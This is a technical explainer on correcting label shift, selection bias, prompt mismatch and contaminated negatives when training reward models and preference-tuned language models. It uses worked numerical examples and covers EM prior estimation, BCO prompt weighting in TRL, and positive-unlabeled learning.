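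Raw averages can rank two language models in the wrong order. Suppose every response from model A scores 5%, while 4% of model B's responses score 95% and the rest score 0.5%. Model A has the higher average, 5.0% compared with 4.3%. After correction, the predicted rates are 0.05% for A and 0.59% for B, so B should get about twelve times as many Love reactions. The order reverses only when the two models' scores are spread very differently. Across the ten models that Han and colleagues compared, raw averages closely tracked changes in the live rate.

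### Where the correction cancels

The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit, so it does not change which of several responses to a prompt scores highest. Han and colleagues trained their language model on the best of four sampled responses, and correcting the Love scores would not have changed which of the four had the highest Love score. They evaluated the reward model with AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, partly because class proportions do not affect it. The correction does not change AUROC either, so AUROC cannot be used to check whether the correction was applied.

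It also cancels in training when the reward is the logit itself, as in *RLBFF* (2025), whose reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With k as the strength of the penalty and R as the reward, the ideal result is:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( R(x, y) / k )

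Subtracting 4.71 from every reward multiplies every response's term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. If the reward is the probability instead of the logit, the correction does not cancel. It shrinks the gap between responses that scored 50% and 90% from 40 percentage points to 6.6, so with the same penalty, training favours the better response much less.

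Combining rewards can also prevent the correction from cancelling. Adding a Love logit to a helpfulness score is harmless, because the constant is still the same for every response. But *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) first turns the logit into a log-probability, log σ(R), so that further improvement counts for less once a response is already good. Adding two log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and the correction can then change which response to a prompt wins. (The numbers are invented.)

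| Response | Love score | Corrected Love score | Probability of being helpful | Product before correction | Product after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but vague | 88% | 6.2% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.031 |
| Plain but useful | 50% | 0.9% | 95% | 0.475 | 0.0085 |

Before the correction, the useful answer scores slightly higher than the vague one. Afterwards, the vague answer leads by a factor of more than three, and a model trained on this reward would learn to avoid plain answers. The corrected probabilities are accurate, but they measure how often people react, and reactions are so rare that the log-probability never levels off. With or without the correction, the probability of a rare reaction is unsuitable for a combined reward that is meant to represent "good enough in both respects".

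### Estimating an unknown prior

The live rate of Love reactions is easy to count. But if "good" means that a careful reviewer would approve the response, nobody knows the live prior without checking live responses. Earlier, reviewers chose 500 good and 500 bad answers from a travel assistant. Suppose a reward model trained on them gives only three possible scores, and its developers run it on labelled examples it has not seen and on 1,000 unlabelled live answers. (These numbers are invented too.)

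| Score | Share of good examples with this score | Share of bad examples with this score | Live answers with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 592 |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 8% | 72% | 208 |

Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns examples of each true class to each predicted class. Counting only a score of 90% as a prediction of "good", the steps are:

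1. On the labelled examples, find how often the model calls good answers good (72%) and how often it calls bad answers good (8%).
2. On the live answers, find how often it predicts "good" (59.2%).
3. Solve 0.592 = 0.72p + 0.08(1 − p), which gives p = 0.512 / 0.64 = 80%.

For two classes, this is the formula used earlier to correct the language-model judge. With more classes, each has its own equation, and inverting the confusion matrix solves them together.

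Saerens and colleagues recommend expectation-maximization, or EM, which uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the training prior, here 50%.
2. Correct every live score using the current estimate of the live prior.
3. Average the corrected scores and use the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The first estimate is the average of the raw scores, 65.4%. Using this as the prior raises the scores to 94.4%, 65.4% and 17.3%, which average 72.6%. The next estimates are 76.1%, 77.8% and 78.8%, and the procedure settles at 80%.

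With either method, the final correction turns scores of 90%, 50% and 10% into 97%, 80% and 31%. If the team used answers with a raw score of 10% as undesirable examples, nearly one in three would be good, rather than the one in ten they would expect, and training would teach the model to avoid those good answers too.

Neither estimate requires retraining the reward model. Lipton and colleagues did retrain their classifiers with weights based on the estimated prior, but Byrd and Lipton found that such weights can lose their effect in deep networks. Correcting the scores after training avoids this problem.

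### How accurate the estimates are

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method, using small neural networks trained on equal numbers from each class. On artificial data in which the true share of one class was 10%, EM's estimate was 14.7% and the confusion matrix's was 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM's estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8% and the confusion matrix's from 21.5% to 31.3%. Correcting the scores with EM raised accuracy on the diabetes dataset from 67.4% to 76.3%. The two methods usually produced similar gains in accuracy.

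The comparison put the confusion matrix method at a slight disadvantage, because Saerens and colleagues calculated the matrix on the network's training examples. A network usually makes fewer errors on those than on new examples, so the matrix understated the network's errors and left the estimates too close to 50%. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by using held-out examples.

EM has a different weakness. It assumes calibrated scores, meaning that 70% of the examples scored at 70% are good. If the travel assistant's reward model were overconfident and gave 97% and 3% instead of 90% and 10%, EM would estimate a prior of 76%. If it were underconfident and gave 80% and 20%, EM would estimate 90%. The confusion matrix method would still estimate 80% in both cases, because the same answers would fall on each side of the cut-off. But correcting individual scores requires good calibration whichever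 method estimates the prior.

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) calibrate the classifier before running EM. For two classes, their method is Platt scaling, which replaces each logit with a × logit + c and fits a and c on held-out labelled examples. In their experiments on image classification, EM with this kind of calibration did better than the confusion-matrix methods. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative that omits c, often left the scores too high or too low on average.

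They also recommend setting p_train to the average calibrated score on the held-out examples, instead of the share of good labels. If half the labels are good but the scores average 55%, EM with p_train set to 50% would estimate a shift even if the live data were identical to the training data. They also proved that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, which removes Saerens and colleagues' concern that EM might stop at a local rather than a global maximum.

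*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why EM tends to be more accurate than the confusion-matrix method once the scores are calibrated. The confusion matrix keeps only the predicted class, so it treats a score of 51% the same as one of 99%. In the paper's experiments, the mean squared error of EM's estimate could be two to ten times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift. The paper also proves that EM finds the true prior, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. For two classes, invertible means that the classifier calls good examples good at a different rate than it calls bad examples good.

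Rare classes can break the second condition. If a classifier never scores any response above 50%, it labels every response bad, and the formula divides by zero. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. The travel assistant's good examples average 75.6%, its bad ones 24.4% and its live answers 65.4%, which again gives p = 80%. If the matrix is still close to non-invertible, their algorithm makes no correction, which is safer than applying a very noisy one.

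### Language-model judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the confusion-matrix formula to language models used as judges, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. The paper shows that the formula stays accurate when the share of correct responses differs between the human-checked examples and the live ones.

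Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, gives an estimate that depends on the share of correct responses among the checked examples. It takes the share of live responses that the judge accepts and adds the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict on the checked examples. For example, suppose half the live responses are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. If 75% of the checked examples are correct, prediction-powered inference estimates that 60% of live responses are correct. If only 25% are, it estimates 40%. The confusion-matrix formula gives 50% in both cases.

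A judge isn't always worth using, however. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena. Having people assess a random sample of the test set directly would have given a more precise estimate than correcting any of the judges, for the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better than direct assessment. Direct human assessment is therefore the first thing to try for a team that can still sample its live responses. The formula is more useful when the only human labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set.

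A judge that works from a prompt alone has no training class ratio to subtract. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) substituted the average probability that the model gives each class on a set of unlabelled examples. They tested EM with this substitute on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options. On simulated shifts, EM reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on a financial sentiment dataset and by 1.8 on a hate speech dataset, the two on which Jev was initially worst calibrated. They found no significant effect on three other datasets, and recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error much further.

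### When users label some responses more than others

Random resampling guarantees label shift, so the correction for Love reactions is reliable as long as the aim is to predict Love reactions. Treating user feedback as a measure of quality requires a further assumption, since users choose which responses to label. The audit's formula for the class ratio also holds for each type of response x, with its own labelling rates a(x) and b(x):

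odds of good among labelled responses of type x = odds of good among all responses of type x × a(x) / b(x)

One constant corrects all the scores if and only if a(x) / b(x) is the same for every type. If a(x) / b(x) varies, the examples within each class have changed as well as the class ratio.

There is good evidence that how often users give feedback varies with the content. Love reactions were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026), which trains a reward model partly on clicks, likes and dislikes, reports that popular categories such as smartphones got plenty of feedback, while niche categories such as ceremonial items often got almost none, even when the content was high quality.

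To calculate the effect on a reward model in a simple case, suppose half of a service's answers end plainly and half with a warm farewell, and 80% of each kind are good. Users press thumbs-up on 0.5% of good plain answers and 1% of good warm ones, and thumbs-down on 3% of bad answers of either kind. For every 1,000 answers of each kind, the plain ones get 4 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, while the warm ones get 8 and 6. A reward model whose only input is the kind of ending scores plain answers at 40% and warm ones at 57%.

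Half of the labels are "good", compared with 80% of live answers, so the correction adds 1.39 to each logit. The predicted probability of being good rises to 73% for plain answers and 84% for warm ones. The average prediction is now 78%, close to the true 80%, but the reward model still scores an answer with a warm ending higher than an equally good one with a plain ending. A language model trained on these scores would learn to avoid plain endings.

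If users rate coding answers less often than poems, regardless of what the answers are like, a(x) / b(x) depends only on the prompt. The error is then the same for every response to that prompt, so it does not affect their ranking, but it still distorts thresholds and comparisons between prompts. The same applies to users who rate unusually often, unless they also prefer a particular style. An error related to tone does affect the ranking, because tone varies between responses to the same prompt.

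*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) estimates quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by modelling the labelling rates of good and bad responses separately. It bases its initial guesses for those rates on the raw counts, assuming that about half the responses are good. For the service where 80% of responses were good, these guesses would imply that users label bad responses 1.5 times as often as good ones, when they actually label them 6 times as often. The paper also argues that the guesses remain valid for new models and products as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. This is doubtful if a new model has a warmer tone or attracts different requests.

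### How to detect the problem

Label shift can be checked without new labels by repeating the confusion-matrix method with a different cut-off. If label shift holds, the method should give about the same prior at every cut-off. For the travel assistant, counting scores of both 90% and 50% as predictions of "good" gives (0.792 − 0.28) / (0.92 − 0.28), which is again 80%. Suppose 300 live answers had scored 50% and 108 had scored 10%, perhaps because users had begun asking about something new. The higher cut-off would still give 80%, but the lower one would give 96%. A gap that large on 1,000 answers means more than the class prior has changed.

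Lipton and colleagues propose a more general test, which is to weight the labelled examples to match the estimated live prior and then check whether their features have the same distribution as those of the unlabelled live examples. A simple version compares a few properties, such as topic, length and tone. In the farewell example, 67% of the labelled good answers and 50% of the labelled bad ones are warm. Weighting them to 80% good gives 63% warm answers, compared with 50% in live traffic. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the problem might lie in a property that nobody measured.

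The audit's random sample of independently judged responses can show whether the scores are biased. The team compares the average corrected score with the share judged good, separately for each topic, tone or group of users. With 400 judgements of each kind of ending, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. That is enough to show that the plain answers' score of 73% is too low, and probably enough to show that the warm answers' score of 84% is too high. Testing on more thumbs ratings would miss the error because they contain the same bias.

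Editing responses tests tone more directly. Adding a farewell to a few hundred answers without changing their content should leave their scores about the same. In the example, the farewell would raise the logit by 0.69, the log of 2, because users reward good warm answers twice as often.

Once the uneven labelling rates are known, the remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its chance of being labelled, as Saerens and colleagues recommend when selection depends on more than the class. Giving the good warm answers half the weight of the good plain ones would bring both kinds to a score of 40%. The constant correction would then raise both to 80%, and the reward model would no longer score answers higher for the farewell.

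## When good and bad labels come from different prompts

A reward model that scores all answers to coding requests too low by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Differences between prompts do more harm when developers train the language model directly on the labels, because making code less likely makes some other kind of reply more likely.

Take the assistant that writes well and codes badly, and suppose its users leave 1,000 labels of each kind:

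| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | 900 | 200 |
| Coding requests | 100 | 800 |

A classifier that labeled every writing example good and every coding example bad, without using the answers, would be right 85% of the time. BCO trains the language model as a classifier, so the model can lower the loss a lot just by responding to what coding answers have in common. Class weights don't help, because there are already as many good examples as bad ones. Setting λ_D = 8 would give good and bad coding examples equal total weight, but good writing examples would then have 36 times the total weight of bad ones.

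### How the model comes to avoid code

Suppose the assistant can reply to a coding request with working code, faulty code or prose that contains no code. Training adjusts a separate score for each reply and one more score that both kinds of code share. The 100 thumbs-up all go to working code and the 800 thumbs-down all go to faulty code. The table shows the result of one large update in which every example pushes equally hard, as at the start of training. (The probabilities are invented.)

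| | Working code | Faulty code | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| After, with every label at full weight | 9.5% | 4.9% | 85.6% |
| After, with each thumbs-down at one-eighth weight | 18.9% | 29.5% | 51.6% |

Working code becomes less likely even though every label is correct. The 800 downward pushes on the shared score outweigh the 100 upward ones, so the model learns to answer coding requests in prose. If each of the 800 gets one-eighth weight, the pushes on the shared score cancel out, and the model learns only what distinguishes working code from faulty code. However, the probability of faulty code then falls much less than it would at full weight.

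The damage depends on how much the two kinds of code share. Without the shared score, the full-weight update would have raised working code slightly, to 17%. Working and faulty programs often differ by only a few characters, so some damage of this kind is likely in a real model.

### Why BCO needs matching prompts

Jung and colleagues justify training on single labels by proving that BCO's cross-entropy loss is always higher than the DPO loss on the corresponding comparisons. Lowering the cross-entropy enough therefore lowers the DPO loss too.

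The proof takes only a few lines. For two responses to the same prompt, let W be the winner's scaled implied reward βr and L the loser's. The DPO loss is −log σ(W − L). From the definition of the logistic function,

σ(W) × σ(−L) = 1 / [ 1 + e^(−W) + e^L + e^(L−W) ]

σ(W − L) = 1 / [ 1 + e^(L−W) ]

The first denominator is larger, so the first quantity is smaller. Taking minus the log of each gives

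−log σ(W − L) < −log σ(W) − log σ(−L)

The right-hand side is BCO's loss for the two responses with δ = 0. It has one term for each response, so it doesn't compare the two directly.

Subtracting the same number δ from W and L leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the inequality holds for any δ. A well-chosen δ brings the two sides closer together. The gap comes from two terms, e^(−(W−δ)) and e^(L−δ). Their product is e^(L−W) whatever δ is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. That happens at

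δ = (W + L) / 2

For example, if W = 3 and L = 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The cross-entropy is 1.36 with δ = 0 but only 0.63 with δ = 2. BCO approximates the best δ with the midpoint between its two class averages. It uses the same δ for every prompt, so that value is rarely the best for any particular pair.

The bound is loose early in training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 and the cross-entropy at 1.39, so the cross-entropy has to halve before the bound guarantees any improvement in the DPO loss. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental. On the two comparison datasets where BCO roughly matched DPO, Jung and colleagues found that setting δ to 0 made the results worse than DPO's but still better than the supervised fine-tuned model's. They also tested on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness scores, treating responses with the top score of 4 as desirable and all others as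 undesirable. On this dataset, BCO beat DPO on all four models they tested, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

The inequality compares a winner and a loser for the same prompt. Averaging the winners' and losers' terms separately preserves the bound as long as both averages cover the same mix of prompts. In the assistant's feedback, the desirable average covers mostly writing prompts and the undesirable average covers mostly coding prompts, so their sum no longer bounds the DPO loss on any one mix of prompts.

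### Weighting the undesirable examples

Write p⁺(x) for the share of desirable examples that have prompt x, and p⁻(x) for the share of undesirable ones. Multiplying the loss of each undesirable example by p⁺(x) / p⁻(x) repairs the average, because

sum over x of p⁻(x) × [ p⁺(x) / p⁻(x) ] × loss(x) = sum over x of p⁺(x) × loss(x)

The undesirable examples now count as if they had the same mix of prompts as the desirable ones. If we treat each topic as a single prompt, a bad writing answer gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a bad coding answer gets 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, the one-eighth weight that protected working code.

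This is importance weighting, and other target mixes are possible. The table gives the total weight of the good and bad examples on each topic.

| Weighting | Writing, good : bad | Coding, good : bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 : 200 | 100 : 800 |
| p⁺/p⁻ on undesirable examples | 900 : 900 | 100 : 100 |
| p⁻/p⁺ on desirable examples | 200 : 200 | 800 : 800 |
| Both classes weighted to live traffic that is half coding | 500 : 500 | 500 : 500 |

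All three weightings balance good and bad examples within each topic, so training compares coding answers with other coding answers. They differ in how much the model learns about each topic. Weighting the undesirable examples, as Jung and colleagues do, concentrates training on writing, which the assistant already does well. The reverse weighting concentrates training on coding but gives each good coding answer a weight of 8, so any quirks those 100 answers share have a large influence. Matching live traffic is a compromise that gives each good coding answer a weight of 5. It requires a sample of live prompts but no further labels.

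If every example already has a topic label, these weights need only counting. Otherwise, Jung and colleagues estimate them with a small classifier:

1. Use an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict whether a prompt came from the desirable or the undesirable set.
3. For each undesirable example, divide the predicted probability of "desirable" by the predicted probability of "undesirable", and use the result as the weight.

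This is much easier than estimating p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) separately, since nearly every prompt is unique. It also takes little compute, because the embedding model has only 137 million parameters.

The classifier must take only the prompts as input. If it also had the responses, it would learn to recognise bad ones and give them the smallest weights, so the clearest failures would have little effect on training. Multi-turn conversations can leak the same information, because the prompt for the latest reply includes the assistant's earlier replies and any complaints about them.

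### When the classes have different sizes

Using the classifier's odds as the weight involves a hidden assumption. By Bayes' rule,

odds that prompt x is from the desirable set = [ p⁺(x) / p⁻(x) ] × [ n_D / n_U ]

The extra factor is the class ratio. Jung and colleagues assume that the classes are equally large, so the factor is 1. Suppose instead that the assistant has 9,000 desirable examples and 1,000 undesirable ones, with the same mix of topics in each class as before. A classifier trained on all 10,000 examples would give odds of 8,100 / 200 = 40.5 for writing prompts and 900 / 800 = 1.125 for coding prompts, both nine times the true ratio.

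Whether this does harm depends on how the trainer combines the losses. The table shows the effective ratio, which here means the total weight of the desirable examples divided by the total weight of the undesirable ones.

| Weight on undesirable examples | All losses added together | Losses averaged within each class |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio (4.5 and 0.125) | 9 | 1 |
| Classifier's raw odds (40.5 and 1.125) | 1 | 0.11 |

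The raw odds work well when the trainer adds all the losses together. They raise the total weight of the 1,000 undesirable examples to 9,000, which corrects both the mix of prompts and the class imbalance. But Jung and colleagues' version of the BCO loss averages within each class, which already balances the classes. Using the raw odds there gives the undesirable class nine times its proper weight, so the model trains mainly on what to avoid. With 200 desirable examples and 2,000 undesirable ones, the same mistake would give the undesirable class a tenth of its proper weight.

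Dividing the classifier's odds by the class ratio recovers the true ratio. Training the classifier on equal numbers of prompts from each class has the same effect.

In the TRL library, prompt weighting is off unless the user supplies an embedding model. Hugging Face sets a default of 1,024 prompts for the classifier but doesn't specify whether they come equally from the two classes. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the BCO loss function returns a separate loss for each example, which suggests but doesn't prove that the trainer averages over all examples. If it does, and the classifier gives the true ratio, a dataset with 9,000 examples in one class and 1,000 in the other keeps an effective ratio of 9 to 1. The current BCO settings include no class weights to correct this.

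Users can check which kind of weight they have by averaging it over the undesirable examples before applying any limits. The true ratio averages 1, since (200 × 4.5 + 800 × 0.125) / 1,000 = 1, while the raw odds average 9. Alternatively, they can repeat each undesirable example nine times before training. The class ratio is then 1, so the raw odds equal the true ratio, and it no longer matters how the trainer combines the losses.

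### Experiments with mismatched prompts

All the direct evidence for prompt weighting comes from the first version of the BCO paper (April 2024). The version that Jung and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025 keeps the bound and δ but leaves out the weighting and its experiments.

One experiment varied the share of prompts that the desirable and undesirable sets had in common. It compared models trained with KTO, BCO, and BCO without prompt weighting against the supervised fine-tuned model from which training started. The test used 300 prompts for each task. One task came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and another from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks written as instructions. Most of the FLAN examples were undesirable.

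When the share of common prompts was 0.25, KTO and unweighted BCO both did worse than the starting model on the FLAN task, while weighted BCO did better. This is consistent with the unweighted methods teaching the model to avoid the usual form of a FLAN answer along with its mistakes. However, nobody examined the answers to see what had changed, and a win rate measured on 300 prompts has a margin of error of up to six percentage points.

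The ShareGPT results fit the explanation less well. Weighting helped most there when the two sets shared more prompts, although the weights should then be closer to 1 and make less difference.

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues simulated live feedback. They took scored responses from UltraFeedback, counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, and trained on responses from one chat model at a time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses had similar numbers of both labels on conversational tasks, but far fewer thumbs-up on FLAN and question-answering tasks. Weighted BCO beat unweighted BCO for both base models and all three sources of responses.

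Experiments on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, separated the contributions of δ and the prompt weights by measuring how often the trained model's responses beat GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

| | Without δ | With δ |
|---|---|---|
| Without prompt weights | 12.18% | 13.75% |
| With prompt weights | 14.84% | 16.16% |

Prompt weighting added 2.7 percentage points without δ and 2.4 with it, so the two techniques seem to help independently, although Jung and colleagues emphasise the benefit of combining them. The gains are small, and the table gives no margins of error. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, a win rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

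The 16.16% result used the average of eight classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data. With a single classifier, the win rate was 14.60%, less than one percentage point above BCO without prompt weights. The text of the first version gives 21.59% and 25.09% for this comparison, which contradicts its table, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Class imbalance may also explain part of the gain. Some tasks had similar numbers of both labels and others had far fewer thumbs-up, so thumbs-down must have outnumbered thumbs-up overall. If Jung and colleagues trained their classifiers without rebalancing the data, the odds would have reduced the total weight of the undesirable class as well as changing its mix of prompts. A run that reduced every undesirable example's weight by the same factor would show how much of the improvement came from matching the prompts.

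They also tried other weights. Weighting the desirable examples by p⁻/p⁺ gave the best result against Llama-2-7b-chat's responses, but against GPT-3.5-Turbo's it did worse than no prompt weighting. Weighting by the classifier's uncertainty, which is highest for prompts equally likely to come from either set, beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. Since that weight does not turn one mix of prompts into the other, part of the benefit may come from giving less weight to prompts found almost entirely in one class.

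### Extreme weights and the limits on them

Weights far from 1 make training depend on few examples. In the original dataset with 1,000 labels of each kind, the 200 bad writing answers have 90% of the undesirable class's total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 246, so for estimating an average, the class's 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 246 unweighted ones.

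Errors in the classifier make this worse. Embeddings often have several hundred dimensions. With 768, a linear classifier can nearly always perfectly separate 1,000 prompts, even if they were assigned to the two classes at random. Unless regularization prevents this, the classifier then produces extreme weights where the true ratio is 1. This may be why averaging eight classifiers helped so much. It is safer to calculate each example's weight with a classifier that wasn't trained on it. If such a classifier can't distinguish the two classes better than chance, there is little measurable mismatch to correct.

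TRL limits weights to between 0.5 and 10. The upper limit stops a single unusual prompt from dominating a batch. The lower limit causes more trouble, because it raises the weight of the assistant's bad coding answers from the correct 0.125 to 0.5. Their total weight is then 400, compared with 100 for the good coding answers. In the example with three possible replies, working code would stay at about 15% while prose rose from 50% to 70%. The default lower limit therefore removes much of the correction for the kind of assistant that Hugging Face uses to explain it. Lowering the "min_density_ratio" setting to 0.1 would restore the correction here.

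Weighting can't help if the two classes have no prompts in common. If every thumbs-up concerned writing and every thumbs-down concerned coding, the correct weight for every undesirable example would be zero, and the model would have no examples of what to avoid. With TRL's limits on the weights, training would continue with all the bad coding answers at half weight and no good coding answers to compare them with. An average weight of 0.5 instead of 1 would be a sign of this problem.

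### When more than the prompts differ

The derivation also assumes that only the prompts differ between the classes. For any given prompt, thumbs-up answers should resemble the winners of a comparison and thumbs-down answers the losers. Uneven labelling rates break this assumption. If users tolerate mistakes in short programs but complain about them in long ones, the labels will associate length with failure within every coding prompt, and weighting the prompts cannot remove that association.

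Differences that the embedding misses cause similar trouble. For example, the good coding answers may come from requests for a single function and the bad ones from requests to repair a large program. If the classifier classifies both only as coding, it will give them the same weight, and the model may still learn to avoid the long answers that hard requests need. Comparing the prompt and answer lengths of good and bad examples within each topic, after weighting, can reveal this.

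For coding, generating more answers to the prompts that drew complaints and keeping those that pass tests can reduce both this problem and the shortage of good examples. If each attempt had a 15% chance of working, eight attempts at each of the 800 prompts would yield at least one working answer for about 580 of them. The real number would probably be lower, because prompts that drew complaints are likely to be harder than average. But each success adds a good answer to a prompt that already has a bad one, and those pairs need no prompt weights.

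## Correcting for good responses among the negatives

Class weights and prompt weights both assume that the labels are correct. But if 70% of a model's responses are acceptable, the simple model of split comparisons implies that 49% of the losers are acceptable too (the contamination rate). Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. It can be used here by treating the losers as unlabeled and estimating the loss on the bad ones alone, without identifying which ones are bad.

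### Subtracting the good responses' share of the loss

Suppose we score every loser as undesirable and call the average loss U. Some losers are bad, with an average loss of N, and the rest are acceptable, with an average loss of P. If c is the contamination rate, then

U = cP + (1 − c)N

and therefore

(1 − c)N = U − cP

We can't measure N directly, but we can compute U from the losers and P from the desirable examples. P is the loss that good responses would have if they were labeled bad.

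With c = 0.49, U = 0.80 and P = 1.10, the good responses contribute 0.49 × 1.10 = 0.54 to the loss on the losers. That leaves 0.26 for the bad responses. Since they make up 51% of the losers, their average loss is 0.26 / 0.51 = 0.51. For a loss that averages within each class, as BCO does, the corrected version is

corrected loss = D + (U − cP) / (1 − c)

where D is the ordinary loss on the desirable examples. The subtraction gives the desirable examples an extra upward push, which on average cancels the downward push on the good responses among the losers.

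In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) worked on a similar problem in biology. They had a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes, but no list of proteins that don't. In a sample of 4,906 proteins from outside the database, 348 turned out to belong in it. They showed that a classifier trained to separate listed proteins from unlisted ones gives the right probabilities up to a constant factor if the listed proteins are a random sample of all the proteins that belong in the database.

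du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, rewrote the error rate so that it needs only positive and unlabeled examples. They showed that class weights alone can make the correction for some losses but not for others. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) extended the approach to convex losses, which are easier to minimise.

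### When the estimate turns negative

Suppose later in training U is still 0.80 but P has risen to 2.0. The subtraction now gives 0.80 − 0.98 = −0.18, but the loss on bad responses can't be negative.

If the acceptable losers also had an average loss of 2.0, they alone would contribute 0.98 to U, but U is only 0.80. The model must therefore score the known good responses higher than the good ones among the losers, most likely because it has memorised the known ones. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the model can keep reducing the corrected loss by raising the scores of the known good responses, without learning anything about bad responses.

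Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replace the subtraction with

max( 0, U − cP )

When the estimate for a batch falls below zero, or below a small negative tolerance, their algorithm takes a step that raises it again. They tested this on a small neural network that separates even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. Without this step, the training loss fell below zero while the test loss rose. With it, the network ended with a lower test loss than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits.

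The clamp makes the loss estimate slightly too high on average, because it removes errors in only one direction. Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows. The bias can still matter in small batches, where a few unusual responses can push the estimate below zero. Language models can easily memorise a few thousand responses, so the clamp should be included when the correction is used to train them.

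### What the correction changes in KTO and BCO

For KTO, the correction may change nothing. KTO's losses for the two labels add up to 1 for any response, which is the symmetry that du Plessis and colleagues require for weights to be sufficient. P therefore equals 1 − D. When the two classes have equal total weight, the corrected loss becomes

D + [ U − c(1 − D) ] / (1 − c) = (D + U − c) / (1 − c)

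This has the same minimum as D + U, the uncorrected loss. Contamination weakens the training signal (to 51% of its strength when c is 0.49) but does not change which kinds of response KTO makes more or less likely.

BCO does need the correction. The table gives its optimal score (βr − δ) with clean negatives and with 49% contamination, for kinds of response that differ in how common they are among good responses relative to bad ones. The scores are calculated with a fixed reference point and equal total weights.

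| Frequency among good responses relative to bad ones | KTO, clean or contaminated | BCO, clean | BCO, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | up | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 times | up | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Equal | neither | 0 | 0 |
| Half | down | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| One-ninth | down | −2.20 | −1.63 |

Contamination doesn't change the sign of any score, but it compresses the scores, especially those of good responses. Even a kind of response that is never bad can't score above 0.71, because it is also common among the negatives. The corrected loss restores the scores in the clean column.

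These results depend on three conditions. First, the positive and negative examples must have equal total weight. Otherwise, a service with 4,000 thumbs up and 996,000 responses without feedback would train its model to avoid nearly everything. Second, the model must treat similar responses alike, because a model that memorises individual examples still learns to make each acceptable response among the negatives less likely. Third, the known good responses must be a random sample of all the good ones.

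### Why comparison winners are a poor sample

The formula for U uses the average loss of the acceptable losers, but in practice P comes from the desirable examples. The two averages match if every good response has the same chance of being labelled. Random thumbs up would satisfy this assumption, but comparisons don't, because a winner has beaten another response and so tends to be better than an acceptable loser. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the more general problem that people may label the examples that are "more obviously positive".

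The correction then subtracts too much. Suppose the acceptable losers have a true average loss of 1.10, but the winners, which the model scores higher, have one of 1.30. Using the winners' figure lowers the estimated loss per bad response from 0.51 to 0.32, so the model seems to handle bad responses better than it does.

The error also varies by kind of response. In the next example, 40% of winners, 80% of acceptable losers and 70% of bad losers are plain answers, and the rest are detailed. (The numbers are invented, and every winner is acceptable.)

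| Per 1,000 losers | Plain | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| All losers | 749 | 251 |
| Subtracted, using winners as the sample | 196 | 294 |
| Left over as "bad" | 553 | −43 |
| Actually bad | 357 | 153 |

The correction leaves too many plain answers among the negatives, so the model still learns to avoid some acceptable ones. It subtracts too many detailed answers, so their count becomes negative and training no longer discourages the bad ones. The model may become wordier without becoming more accurate.

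*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposes a weaker assumption, that the chance of an example being labeled may depend on its attributes. This would help if longer answers won more often and length were the only difference. But in comparisons, the chance of winning depends on quality itself, which is what the model is being trained to learn.

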